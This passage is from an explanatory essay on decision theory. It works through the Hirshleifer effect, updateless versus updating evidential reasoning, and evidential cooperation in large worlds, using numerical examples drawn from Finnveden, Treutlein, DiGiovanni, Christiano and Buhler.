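Insurance has the same weakness. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) considers people who own claims to corn that pay out in different states of the world and who can trade them to spread their risks. If somebody announces the true state before trading opens, claims on the other state become worthless, and their owners have nothing left to trade with. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer concludes that risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

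Suppose Alice will have $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, Bob will have the reverse, and the chance of rain is 50%. Each person's utility is the square root of the dollars they have. Without an agreement, each expects a utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If they agree to share equally, each is sure of $50, which has a utility of about 7.1. But if they hear a reliable forecast of rain before they sign, Alice expects a utility of 10 without sharing, so she won't agree to it.

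In the coin agreement, Alice and Bob don't mind risk, and they gain instead because each dollar paid delivers $10. If it delivered only $1, the policy would be worth 0.5c − 0.5, which is never positive, although the same transfers might still be good insurance for people who disliked risk.

Hirshleifer's contracts also hold once made. People who have already traded to the positions they want have no reason to fear the announcement, as long as corn is only being exchanged. But bad news can undo an unenforced agreement at any time before payment.

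Early information can also help. Hirshleifer notes that if people can produce corn as well as trade it, a public forecast lets them invest for the coming weather. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to trade risks. Under some conditions, society is better off without public information, even if it is free and accurate.

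An updateless Alice can avoid the harm and keep the benefit. She can look at the coin as soon as it lands, because she still judges her policy by the even odds she started with. She can also let the policy depend on news about the size of the gain, and refuse to pay when her dollar would bring Bob only 50 cents. This leaves open whether she has any reason to keep judging her policy by those odds after she has seen the coin.

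### The case for the earlier belief, and a reply

The usual argument appeals to dynamic consistency. If a plan was best when Alice made it, and nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for, she should still carry it out. She knew that the coin might pick her. If she had expected before the toss to go back on her word, she would have paid up to $2 for a device that forced her to keep it. It seems odd to buy such a device when she could simply pay the dollar.

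One of Nesov's readers makes a similar point by imagining that Omega's coin had come up heads. Omega then tells you that you would have received $10,000 if you were someone who pays on tails, and you wish you were. Another reader answers that the coin has in fact come up tails, and that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely.

Inconsistency can also cost money. Suppose a neighbour sells Alice a bond for 50 cents, under which she forfeits $2 if the coin picks her and she doesn't pay Bob. After the toss, the neighbour offers to cancel it for 90 cents. If she judges each offer by what she knows at the time, she buys the bond, and if the coin picks her, she buys the cancellation too. If Bob does the same, neither ever pays the other, and each spends 95 cents on average for nothing. (An Alice who foresaw the second offer wouldn't have bought the bond, so this catches only the short-sighted.)

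DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the argument from consistency. On his view, an evidential reasoner takes the best act that is actually available. If she can commit herself before the toss, she does. If she hasn't committed herself, then after the toss she can only lose a dollar or keep it, so she keeps it. These choices are consistent because she takes the best available option in both cases. The paper is mainly about updating on one's own existence, which matters more in bargains among many parties.

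A critic may ask in what sense she holds her updated beliefs if she commits to ignoring them. DiGiovanni answers that she uses her beliefs whenever she really has a decision to make, and that making the commitment was such a decision. Others hold, as a basic principle, that decisions should be optimal by some prior. He doesn't claim to refute them, but he sees no motivation for the principle. In his view, the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist, and a loss that appears only from a standpoint you never occupied is no reason to act. So a person "born into" Omega's game should keep the $100. His view has a precedent in the philosopher Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality" (2015), which holds that what is rational for you now depends on your present state of mind and not on consistency with your earlier selves.

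The remark about standpoints fits Omega's game better than it fits the coin agreement, because Alice did occupy a standpoint before the toss and knew what the toss would decide. DiGiovanni's other point still applies to her, so whether she should pay depends on whether she committed herself. If making up her mind counts as a commitment, his reasoner pays. If she remains free to reconsider, paying is a pure loss, and a Bob who resembles her would have reconsidered too. Defenders of the earlier belief can say that a rational person should be able to make a decision and stick to it. That ability would be useful, but its usefulness doesn't show that an Alice who lacks it makes a mistake when she keeps her dollar.

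### Binding oneself, and to which prior

Both sides can agree that Alice should bind herself now for future tosses. In reply to a reader, DiGiovanni says that an agent should bind itself to the prior it holds at the time of binding. Doing this on Wednesday commits Alice to pay if Thursday's coin picks her. But if she already knows that Tuesday's coin picked her, binding herself to honour that toss would lose her $1, so she leaves that toss out of the commitment.

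When she binds herself, doing so must also be evidence about whether Bob binds himself. If she already knows that he bound himself last week, her influence is zero, and binding herself costs her 50 cents on average. Her decision to bind herself also doesn't settle what she should have done without binding herself. DiGiovanni's reasoner and a convinced updateless reasoner may both sign on Wednesday and still disagree about what she should have done on Tuesday.

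The same reader wondered why the date of binding should matter so much. Suppose you resolve today to adopt today's prior if you ever become convinced of updatelessness. If that happens, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the subject, and that only an accident stopped you. Why not then act on the prior you had at fifteen? DiGiovanni answers that there is no accident to correct, because the only person who would regret it is a hypothetical earlier self whose view he doesn't share. Another reader objected to binding at all, because a later self will know more and few people would want their ten-year-old selves to have had such power over them.

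Whether paying is the better policy can depend on the choice of prior. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Some readers replied that No-mega is hardly worth considering once you have met Omega. Another objected that an updateless reasoner isn't supposed to use that observation. It is hard to say which policy is best under a very early prior, which would have to cover every predictor that might have existed, whereas Alice at least knows roughly what she believes when she binds herself.

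Sometimes nobody ever held the prior that the argument requires. In Omega's game, you learn the rules and the result together, so you never knew the rules without knowing the result. The problem is worse if Alice and Bob replace the coin with a distant digit of π and agree that Alice pays if it is odd. Even odds are reasonable before either has worked out the digit, but once Alice has done so, going back to even odds means reasoning as though the arithmetic could have come out differently.

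In a bargain, the parties' choices of prior also affect each other. If Bob judges by what he knows after the toss, he never pays, whatever Alice's policy is. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob uses the same earlier belief as she does and makes the same decision, and that otherwise he refuses. Her influence is then 0.2, and the policy is worth 50 cents to her, but it would be worth nothing if the chance were 10%.

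They may also want to use different priors. Suppose both thought the coin was fair on Monday and learned on Tuesday that it has a 90% chance of picking Alice. "Pay if chosen" is worth $2 to each of them at c = 0.5 under Monday's belief, but −$0.40 to Alice and $4.40 to Bob under Tuesday's. Bob will say that they should judge the agreement by Monday's belief, and Alice has a reason to prefer Tuesday's, so they have to agree on how much of what they have learned to disregard before they can agree on who pays.

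## A compromise among many distant parties

Oesterheld proposed evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) in 2017. The parties to ECL will never exchange a signal, whereas those to the coin agreement knew of each other and of the coin.

The universe is probably very large and may be infinite, so it probably contains vast numbers of civilisations too far apart to affect one another. Treutlein thinks some of them are likely to contain agents so similar to humans that what humans do is evidence of what those agents do. Some of these agents will have different values, and they may be able to promote each other's values with little sacrifice. A party that compromises with others' values then has evidence that similar parties elsewhere are compromising too, and that some of them are promoting what it values.

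The parties don't have to like each other, but each has to care about what happens far away. Someone who wants only her own comfort gains nothing from civilisations that can't reach her, but if Alice wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, she can gain from a factory she will never see. Nobody repays anybody in particular. Alice compromises because she expects more paperclips to exist if she does than if she doesn't.

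If the argument is right, it could change what altruists should do. Treutlein mentions Oesterheld's example of moral advocacy. Someone who campaigns for her own values gets evidence that agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the campaigns may cancel out.

### From one factory on each side to many

Finnveden illustrates ECL with two manufacturers. Alice wants paperclips to exist, and in her part of the universe a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob, who lives far away, wants staples to exist, and each product costs him $6 to make. Each has an influence of 0.1 over the other.

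If Alice gives up one paperclip, she can make six staples. If Bob gives up one staple, he can make one paperclip. The test for two parties gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far below the 1 that a deal requires. Alice would want more than ten paperclips from Bob for each one she gave up, but Bob would make less than one.

Finnveden then supposes that the universe contains a huge number n_A of paperclip makers in Alice's situation and a huge number n_B of staple makers in Bob's. Each party has an influence of 0.2 over each of the others on its own side and 0.1 over each party on the other side. Let c_AA be a paperclip maker's influence over another paperclip maker, and c_BB a staple maker's influence over another staple maker.

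Alice gains if c_AB · n_B · g_A > c_AA · n_A · l_A.

Bob gains if c_BA · n_A · g_B > c_BB · n_B · l_B.

If one side can adjust how much it helps, some deal benefits both sides exactly when

(c_AB · c_BA · g_A · g_B) / (c_AA · c_BB · l_A · l_B) > 1.

With Finnveden's numbers, this is (0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6) / (0.2 × 0.2 × 1 × 1) = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

Influence over one's own side now counts against joining. When Alice was the only paperclip maker, joining meant losing one paperclip for certain. When there are a million, her joining is evidence that other paperclip makers are also making fewer. Suppose there are a million factories on each side, and the plan asks each staple maker to make 2.5 paperclips for every one that a paperclip maker gives up. If Alice joins, she expects another 200,000 paperclip makers to join and give up one paperclip each, and another 100,000 staple makers to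 join and make 250,000 paperclips in total. She therefore expects a net gain of about 50,000 paperclips, and the one her own factory gives up is negligible.

With equal numbers on both sides, Alice accepts any rate above 2 paperclips for each one given up, and Bob accepts any rate below 3. The Nash bargaining solution is a rate of 2.5.

With n factories on each side, Alice gives up her own paperclip by joining, plus 0.2 for each of the other n − 1 paperclip makers. At these levels of influence, a deal becomes possible once each side has 18 factories, so it doesn't require a vast universe. It does require imperfect correlation among parties with the same values. If every paperclip maker were certain to do as Alice does, and every staple maker as Bob does, the test would give 0.06 again, however many of them there were.

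Two features of the formula matter for judging ECL. First, n_A and n_B cancel, because the terms of the deal can make up for any imbalance in numbers. If everyone knows that there are twice as many staple makers as paperclip makers, the two sides can still agree by having each staple maker make half as many paperclips. Second, the formula depends only on the ratio of a party's influence over the other side to its influence over its own side. If all the influences were a hundred times smaller, the test would still give 1.5, although there would have to be more factories before Alice could ignore her own.

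Finnveden expects the product of the two ratios to be below 1 in any reasonable situation, because agents should usually have more influence over those who resemble them. In his example, someone accepts evidential decision theory and thinks that few humans do but many AI systems do. She might have more influence over the average AI system than over the average human, but the AI systems would then have correspondingly little influence over humans. He says he hasn't worked out which conditions on the parties' beliefs would guarantee a product below 1. In the paperclip example, each ratio is one-half, so the gains must be more than 4 times the losses, and they are 6 times the losses.

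The formula also assumes that every paperclip maker is in exactly the same situation as every other, that the same is true of the staple makers, and that everyone knows this. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation would survive a good deal of variation, but fair terms would then be harder to find.

### When each side thinks it is more common

The numbers cancel only if the two sides agree about them, and Finnveden points out that they may not, because each party treats its own existence as evidence that parties like it are common.

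Suppose that, before anyone knows who they are, two universes are equally likely. In one, about 79% of the parties make paperclips and the rest make staples. In the other, the shares are reversed. When Alice learns that she makes paperclips, she raises the probability of the first universe from 50% to 79%. She now expects paperclip makers to be about 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% of the population, which is twice the share of staple makers. Bob, who makes staples, starts from the same prior and concludes that staple makers are twice as numerous.

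Alice now needs a rate above 4 paperclips for each one given up, because she thinks twice as many parties bear the cost as provide the benefit. Bob won't go above 1.5, for the same reason. Each side's estimate halves its benefit relative to its cost, so the test value falls from 1.5 to 0.375 and they have no deal. Even a small disagreement can prevent a deal, since it fails if each side overestimates its relative numbers by more than about 22%.

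Alice and Bob assign different probabilities because each has evidence that the other lacks, not because either has made a mistake. If they were two randomly chosen parties who met and shared their evidence, they would find one paperclip maker and one staple maker and return to even odds, but in ECL they can't meet.

Parties who judge their policies by the shared prior avoid this problem. Under that prior, each side expects to be half the population, so the test still gives 1.5 and any rate between 2 and 3 is acceptable. Parties using participation-level reasoning therefore reject a deal here that they would accept using updateless policy-level reasoning, even though influence is the same under both.

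### Counting the same evidence twice

In *EDT with updating double counts*, Paul Christiano gives a reason to think Alice's updated calculation is wrong. He imagines a bet on a mathematical statement that you initially consider 50% likely. A calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". You should presumably now be 99% confident, but if you reason evidentially, you may bet as though you were 99.99% confident.

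To see why, suppose there are many copies of Alice, each with her own calculator. Any copy whose calculator shows "true" will decide as she does, and Alice cares about their total winnings. The bet pays $10 if the statement is true and loses $5,000 if it is false.

If she considers only her own bet, its expected value is 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $5,000 = −$40.10, so she should refuse.

If she also considers her influence over her copies, she notes that 99% of them will see "true" if the statement is true, and only 1% if it is false. Averaged over all the copies, accepting seems to be worth

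0.99 × 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $9.30.

The calculator's reading has entered twice, first when Alice raised her confidence to 99%, and again when she counted how many copies would be betting. If she drops the first step and uses her original 50%, she gets

0.5 × 0.99 × $10 − 0.5 × 0.01 × $5,000 = −$20.05,

and she refuses. This calculation leads her to bet only at odds that suit 99% confidence, although she has never updated. The number of copies who see each reading already takes account of how reliable the calculator is. Christiano concludes that being updateless is more or less obligatory for an evidential reasoner.

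The double count leads Alice to accept bets that she could have known in advance would lose money on average, even if the reading is real evidence and the copies who bet are a real consequence of her decision. Suppose she also accepts a matching bet whenever her calculator says "false". Whatever the truth is, 99% of her copies then win $10 and 1% lose $5,000, for an average loss of $40.10 each. One reader of Christiano's post makes a similar objection, citing a 2017 paper by Conitzer that shows evidential reasoners can be led into a sure loss over time if they update by treating themselves as a random sample of observers. The reader concludes that evidential decision theory shouldn't be combined with updating on any empirical evidence, but is unsure about evidence from logic or mathematics.

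The paperclip makers' share of the population also enters Alice's calculation twice. Learning that she is a paperclip maker makes a universe with more of them more probable, and her decision affects more of them in that universe. Together, these effects turned an even prior into a two-to-one advantage for her own side.

A purely selfish bettor avoids the problem, because she has only one bet to consider however many copies she has. This doesn't rescue ECL, which applies only to parties who care about what happens elsewhere. Such a party has to give up either the update or part of its influence, or explain why the sure loss is acceptable.

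### How gains shrink with belief in the other side

Treutlein's model of ECL keeps the updated beliefs and works out how much trade survives. Chance assigns each party a type, which includes its values and its circumstances. A party learns its own type t and then assigns a probability p(t′ | t) to any other party's having type t′. Treutlein assumes that each party's contribution to a value system simply adds to the others' contributions. This suits someone who wants more total wellbeing in the universe, but not someone who wants a higher average. He also assumes that only a party's type matters, not which party it is. With n parties, the expected utility of a joint plan for type t is then

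u_tt + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) · u_t′t,

where u_t′t is the utility that a party of type t′ produces for type t. When n is large, a party can ignore the first term, which is what it produces for itself. A compromise benefits type t if the gains from other types, weighted by the probability of meeting those types, exceed the losses from its own type, weighted by the probability of meeting its own.

This resembles Finnveden's inequality, with posterior beliefs in place of numbers and influences. Treutlein argues that these beliefs can also reflect doubts about whether others reason similarly enough. If the two sides are equally numerous, Alice's influences of 0.1 and 0.2 have the same effect as a belief of 1/3 in the other type. If she thinks her own side is twice as numerous, the equivalent belief falls to 1/5. If she is certain that everyone shares her type, no trade is possible.

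Treutlein's main example has two types with equal resources and diminishing returns. Suppose each party has one unit of resources, and spending x on a cause produces √x. Let p be each type's belief in the other, and s the share that every party gives to the other type's cause. The compromise is then worth

(1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s

to each type. The best share is

s = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Without a compromise, each type gets 1 − p. With the best one, it gets √(p² + (1 − p)²).

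When p is 1/2, each party gives away half its resources and gains 41%. When p is 1/4, it gives away 10% and gains 5.4%. When p is 0.1, it gives away 1.2% and gains 0.6%. As p falls, the other type gives less help, and Alice also gives less weight to that help. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term from Armstrong. For small p, each effect is roughly proportional to p, so the gain is roughly proportional to p².

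Gains fall more slowly when returns are logarithmic, as in Drexler's "Paretotopia" model. For a rough comparison, suppose that spending a share x of one's resources produces ln(1 + 1,000x):

| Belief in the other type | Share given, square-root returns | Gain | Share given, logarithmic returns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 5.9% |

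With these logarithmic returns, a party that gives away 10% of its resources reduces its own cause's output by only 1.5%, while the other cause gets 67% of what a full budget would have produced. With square-root returns, the same gift reduces the party's own output by 5% and gives the other cause 32%. Whether ECL is worth much to a party with a small p therefore depends heavily on how quickly the returns on its own projects diminish.

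With more than two types, some of them may do better by leaving the general compromise, as Alice and Bob did in the button game. Treutlein proves that when contributions add up, there is always some compromise that no group can improve on by leaving, provided the group expects the worst response from everyone else. (He counts only responses that are efficient for those outside the group, so they can't make pure threats.)

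### Whose utility the prior serves

If Alice reasons from the prior, the probability she assigns to the other type rises to 1/2, and the compromise looks much better. But she also has to decide whether to keep her paperclip values when she reasons this way.

In the square-root example with p = 1/4, a prior that produces this belief makes two universes equally likely, one with about 85% paperclip makers and one with about 85% staple makers. Suppose Alice cares about paperclips throughout and judges policies by this prior. She expects half the population to be of each type, so she gives away half her resources and counts the result as a 41% gain.

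By Alice's posterior belief, the same policy is a loss. If both types give away half, she gets √0.5 = 0.707 whichever type is more common. She would have expected 0.75 without a compromise, so she is 5.7% worse off. If paperclip makers are the majority, their cause loses 17% under the policy. If they are the minority, it gets almost five times as much as it would have without a compromise. The policy looks good under the prior because the prior gives half the weight to the universe where they are the minority, which Alice now thinks is only 15% likely.

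Now suppose that a party's values depend on its type, even when it judges a policy in advance. It expects to care about paperclips if it turns out to be a paperclip maker, and about staples if it turns out to be a staple maker. In either case, it will probably be in a universe where its own type is the majority. Its expected utility before it learns its type is therefore

0.75√(1 − s) + 0.25√s,

which is the formula it would use after learning its type. It gives away 10% and expects to gain 5.4%. In this symmetric example, going back to the prior makes no difference unless the party also holds its values fixed.

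A third party that cared equally about paperclips and staples in each universe, regardless of how many parties supported each, would maximise √(1 − s) + √s and give away half. Alice chose the same policy by combining the prior with her own values.

The earlier self who would have wanted the 41% in advance cares only about paperclips but doesn't yet know that she is a paperclip maker. Unlike Alice before the coin toss, she may never have existed, since perhaps nobody has ever wanted paperclips without already having the evidence that wanting them provides.

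An updateless Alice can reply that she cares about paperclips in every universe that is possible under her prior, so the policy serves her values exactly. This reply is coherent, but it is a claim about her values as well as her reasoning. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world and thinks it would be a mistake to pretend otherwise. Alice doesn't know which universe is real, but on his view she should use her current probabilities, and she then prefers to give away 10%.

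### Whether ECL can guide action

Even if the parties settle on a belief and a set of values, they may have much less influence over those who want something else than over those who share their values. For this reason, DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide humans, and he extends the doubt to early AI systems and probably to advanced superintelligences.

In Finnveden's formula, such a difference sharply raises the ratio of gains to losses that a deal needs. If each party's influence over the other side is half its influence over its own, the gains must exceed the losses by a factor of 4. If it is a tenth, the factor is 100, and if it is a hundredth, the factor is 10,000. A larger universe doesn't help, because Alice then influences more paperclip makers as well as more staple makers, so the losses grow along with the gains.

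Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) that agents whose decisions are correlated might also have similar values. ("Cause prio" is how altruists rank the causes they could work on.) He reasons that the correlation probably comes from a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which will also have shaped the agents' values. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related, although unrelated species do sometimes evolve similar features. He also asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to match herself before lunch or a randomly chosen stranger elsewhere in the universe who also accepts ECL.

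Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are correlated only if they accept the same decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even the same agent might reach a different conclusion on another day, in a different mood or after hearing the argument from somebody else. So he expects the agents correlated with her either to share her values, leaving her nothing to trade, or to have values she can't predict. If she tries to help them anyway, she is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain. Buhler accepts that ECL is rational in theory. He also warns that he overstated his views in the piece and may no longer hold them.

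The comparison with Alice before lunch shows that she has more influence over near-copies than over strangers, but the formula uses her average influence over everyone who shares her values. Suppose her influence is 0.9 over near-copies and 0.01 over everyone else, whatever their values. If near-copies make up 1% of those who share her values, her average influence over her own side is about 0.019, less than twice her influence over the other side. If Bob is in the same position, the test in the paperclip example gives about 1.7, so they can still make a deal. If near-copies make up 10%, the average rises to 0.099 and the test falls to 0.06. Whether the doubt holds therefore depends on how often distant agents arrive at the same values from different origins, and whether those agents are any more correlated with Alice than everyone else is.

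Fragile correlations aren't enough to defeat ECL either. If moods and accidents weaken all of Alice's correlations equally, the ratio stays the same. Buhler treats correlation as either present or absent, which he says is a simplification. But an evidential reasoner can act on a small difference in probability if enough parties are involved.

Updateless reasoning might also help. If Alice and Bob each choose a policy for both paperclip makers and staple makers, and judge it from the same standpoint, they face the same choice. Alice's influence over staple makers could then approach her influence over other paperclip makers. With an influence of 0.2 over everyone, the test gives 6 instead of 1.5. But Alice and Bob would need to set aside their own values as well as their evidence, since otherwise she would judge the policy by how many paperclips it produces and he by how many staples. DiGiovanni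 rejects updatelessness and so wouldn't accept this remedy.

A party may also be able to help others without knowing exactly what they want. Suppose Alice thinks the other side is equally likely to want staples or pins. Making staples then has half the expected benefit, so the result of the test falls from 1.5 to 0.75. But if she has an option that is worth five staples to those who want staples and five pins to those who want pins, the result is 1.25. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* suggests such an option. If humans build artificial general intelligence (AGI), they could make it cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it shares human values. This would plausibly benefit many agents even if nobody could identify them.

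Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AI could benefit or harm alien civilisations. This is his best guess, and it relies on his intuition that we would care a little about alien values even without ECL. If the original value is small, whether ECL changes anyone's plans may depend on where in that range the multiplier falls. The estimate also depends on how human influence over aliens compares with human influence over other humans, and DiGiovanni and Finnveden disagree about this.

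DiGiovanni has since said that he thinks his doubts basically hold up, but that other subjects matter more. The Center on Long-Term Risk has done some ECL research itself, but its *Overview* of research on ECL says that the topic is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

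## Choosing a successor or gathering evidence before the deal

Before bargaining, a party may be able to appoint an agent that reasons differently to act for it, or to find out how closely the parties' choices are linked.

### Deploying an agent

Finnveden imagines Alice and Bob each sending an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent can pay $1 to give the other side $10. Alice and Bob can each choose a defector, which never pays, or an updateless agent, which uses its owner's prior beliefs to compare the expected utility of paying and refusing. If both choose updateless agents, the agents will almost certainly act alike.

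Finnveden also assumes that no party predicts another, in the sense that Alice thinks her choice gives no evidence about anything Bob might observe, apart from his own choice and its effects. So neither side sees which agent the other has deployed.

Alice is an evidential reasoner. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either agent, and that her own choice of agent is no evidence about his.

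If she deploys the updateless agent, it pays, and she expects 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4.

If she deploys the defector, she expects 0.5 × $10 = $5.

Alice therefore deploys the defector. The updateless agent would pay because half the time its counterpart on Bob's side is another updateless agent, which gives it an influence of 0.5 over that side. But Alice chooses only which agent to send, and that choice has no influence over Bob's side.

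Now suppose her choice is evidence about Bob's. Let q₁ be the probability that Bob deploys an updateless agent if she does, and q₀ the probability that he deploys one if she deploys a defector. As long as the updateless agents still pay, hers is worth 10q₁ − 1 and the defector is worth 10q₀. She should deploy the updateless agent if q₁ − q₀ is above 0.1, which is the participation test applied to deployment instead of payment. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the updateless agent is worth $5 and the defector $4.

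Alice's choice of agent can also have more influence over Bob's choice than her agent's act has over his agent's act. Suppose her choice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob's, but the agents work so differently that neither one's act is evidence of the other's. An updateless agent that reasons evidentially would then refuse to pay, and Alice would do better to deploy an agent built simply to pay. If Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to send such an agent when she does, it is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 more to her than an agent that refuses.

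### The parent's correlations

Finnveden suspects that, in general, if nobody predicts anybody, an evidential reasoner wants her successor to help the parties she was correlated with when she chose it. She doesn't want it to help others just because its own choices are correlated with theirs.

This differs from standard updateless evidential theory, even though both use the parent's prior to evaluate expected outcomes. The standard theory conditions on the successor paying, while the parent conditions on her deploying a successor that pays. In Finnveden's example, the results differ by $5, because the standard theory counts half a chance of $10 as a benefit of paying and Alice expects to get that anyway.

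An evidential reasoner who can bind her future conduct therefore becomes a particular kind of policy-level reasoner. She evaluates whole rules by what she believes when she binds herself, and counts only the influence that her choice of rule has. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) describes such a successor as the result of committing to the policy that is best by one's current beliefs. As with DiGiovanni's form of binding, the commitment comes too late if Omega has already asked for the $100.

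A causal reasoner can make the same kind of commitment, but her successor will keep different agreements from an evidential reasoner's. Suppose Omega makes its prediction, the reasoner then commits herself, and Omega later asks for $100. The causal reasoner's successor refuses because the commitment can't have caused an earlier prediction, while the evidential reasoner's successor may pay because the commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

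An evidential reasoner who can choose her successor may thus choose one that reasons differently. Finnveden doesn't have an exact algorithm for the successor he describes. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent persist over time, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### When influence runs in a circle

The successor problem separates Alice's influence from her agent's. Influence can also differ between parties, and can even run in one direction only.

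Finnveden places Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. Each can pay $1 to give $10 to the person on their right, after learning what that person did. (To start the game, a randomly chosen person hears a random report.) Alice has little influence over Carol because she already has good evidence of what Carol did. She has no such evidence about Bob, so her choice can still give her strong evidence about his.

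Alice can help only Carol, and only Bob can help Alice. If Alice's influence over Bob is 0.5, paying Carol is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 to Alice. Her lack of influence over Carol doesn't matter, because she needs nothing from Carol.

In another version, each player has two buttons, one for helping each of the other players. Pressing a button costs the presser $1 and gives the chosen player $3. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has 0.5 over Carol, and Carol has 0.5 over Alice. Nobody has any influence in the other direction.

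Alice does better by helping Carol, who can influence her, than by helping Bob, whom she can influence. If she helps Carol, the matching choice for Bob is to help Alice, who can influence him. Helping Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice. If she helps Bob, the matching choice for him is to help Carol, whom he can influence, so Alice loses her dollar and gets nothing back. If all three help the person who can influence them, each pays $1, receives $3 and finishes $2 ahead.

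So each player helps the one who can influence them. Finnveden compares this with a market in which everybody must settle their debts before leaving the room. Alice's influence over Bob works like a desire for Bob's goods. It gives Bob a reason to serve her, provided she has something to offer somebody else in the market. Finnveden applies the same idea to uncertainty about who exists. Alice should favour parties who think she is likely to exist, rather than parties she thinks are likely to exist.

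Everyone also needs a reason to take part. If Carol had no influence over anybody, she would gain nothing by helping, so Bob would have no reason to help Alice, and Alice would have no reason to help Carol. Finnveden thinks the arrangement needs a closed circle of influence or an infinite line.

The general test for two parties extends to a circle. If the players can scale their help up or down, some set of payments benefits everyone when the product of all their influences and benefit-to-cost ratios is above 1. Here the product is 0.5³ × 3³ ≈ 3.4. If Alice's influence over Bob falls to 0.2, the product is still 1.35, although equal payments of $1 no longer benefit her. They could agree that Alice pays $1, Carol $1.36 and Bob $1.84, with each payment tripling on the way. Alice then expects to gain about $0.10, Carol $0.14 and Bob $0.20. If any of the three influences is zero, the product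 is zero and no set of payments benefits everyone.

### Paying to learn about influence

Finnveden next lets the players pay for better estimates of their influence on each other. Each influence of 0.5 now means a 50% chance of complete influence and a 50% chance of none. Three more buttons, at 10 cents each, reveal whether Alice can influence Bob, whether Bob can influence Carol, and whether Carol can influence Alice. The three facts are independent, and any player can press any button. Everyone begins by committing to a full policy, which specifies what to look up and how to act on each answer.

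Alice considers three policies for dealing with Carol. The receipts below include only the money she would expect from Bob given each policy.

| Alice's policy | Expected payment to Carol | Cost of evidence | Expected receipts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1.00 | $0 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if I can influence Bob | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay only if Carol can influence me | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

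Alice's only reason for paying is her influence over Bob, and checking it first saves her 50 cents on average. But if Bob adopts the matching policy, he checks his influence over Carol and half the time finds that he has none. He then keeps his dollar, even if Alice has complete influence over his choice of policy. This lowers her expected receipts from $1.50 to $0.75.

Alice can save the same 50 cents without this loss by checking whether Carol can influence her. Bob's matching policy is to pay Alice only if she can influence him. If his check shows that she can, he pays. If she can't, he may keep his dollar, but no policy of hers would have made him more likely to pay.

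Alice gains nothing by making both checks. She would then pay Carol a quarter of the time and spend 20 cents on buttons. Bob would likewise pay only if both of his checks succeeded, so she would expect to receive $0.75, and the policy would be worth $0.30.

The two methods can again lead to different choices. Suppose the buttons are free, and everyone presses the one that shows whether their beneficiary can influence them. The policy of paying on a favourable answer is then worth $1 to each player. Suppose each player also learns from a notice whether they can influence the person who might help them. A participation-level reasoner who learns that she has no such influence keeps her dollar. If all three do this, each pays only a quarter of the time, and the arrangement is worth 50 cents to each instead of $1. Policy-level reasoners who committed before seeing the notice would ignore it.

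Taken literally, Finnveden's conclusion suggests that parties should settle on a first guess about whom they can influence and never examine it, unless the answer bears on another question, such as who can influence them. He calls the conclusion "quite wild", doesn't fully endorse this summary of it, and says he remains puzzled.

The buttons could stand for two kinds of discovery. One is ordinary evidence about whether Bob uses a procedure like Alice's. The other is progress on a philosophical question: Alice might know everything relevant about Bob's reasoning and still be unsure how much evidence her choice provides about his. Finnveden warns that the second kind is harder to model. Standard probability theory has trouble with uncertainty about logical facts, and more trouble with uncertainty about philosophy.

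### When both parties learn the same thing

The puzzle disappears if one fact settles the influence in both directions. Suppose Alice and Bob face the $1-for-$3 exchange, and each can buy a report on how similar they are. A favourable report raises each party's influence to 0.5, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.1. If p is the probability of a favourable report and k is its price, the policies are worth:

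Pay without looking: 0.5p − 0.7(1 − p)

Buy the report and pay only if it is favourable: 0.5p − k

| Probability of a favourable report | Pay without looking | Pay only if favourable, before the report's price | Most the report is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −$0.46 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 0.5 | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 0.8 | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |
| 0.9 | $0.38 | $0.45 | $0.07 |

Without the report, Alice would refuse the deal if a favourable report were unlikely and pay if one were likely. The report is worth buying in the first case because it might make a deal possible, and in the second because it might save her from a bad one. Finnveden concludes that in symmetrical cases people will always buy such evidence if it is cheap enough and could change their decision. The report covers both Alice's influence and Bob's, so she doesn't have to choose which to check.

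The parties may disagree about how likely a favourable report is. If Alice puts the probability at 0.1 and Bob at 0.5, the conditional deal is worth 5 cents to her and 25 cents to him, before subtracting the cost of the report. Both will buy the report if it costs less than 5 cents. At 10 cents only Bob would want it, so Alice would no longer have a reason to make a choice corresponding to his.

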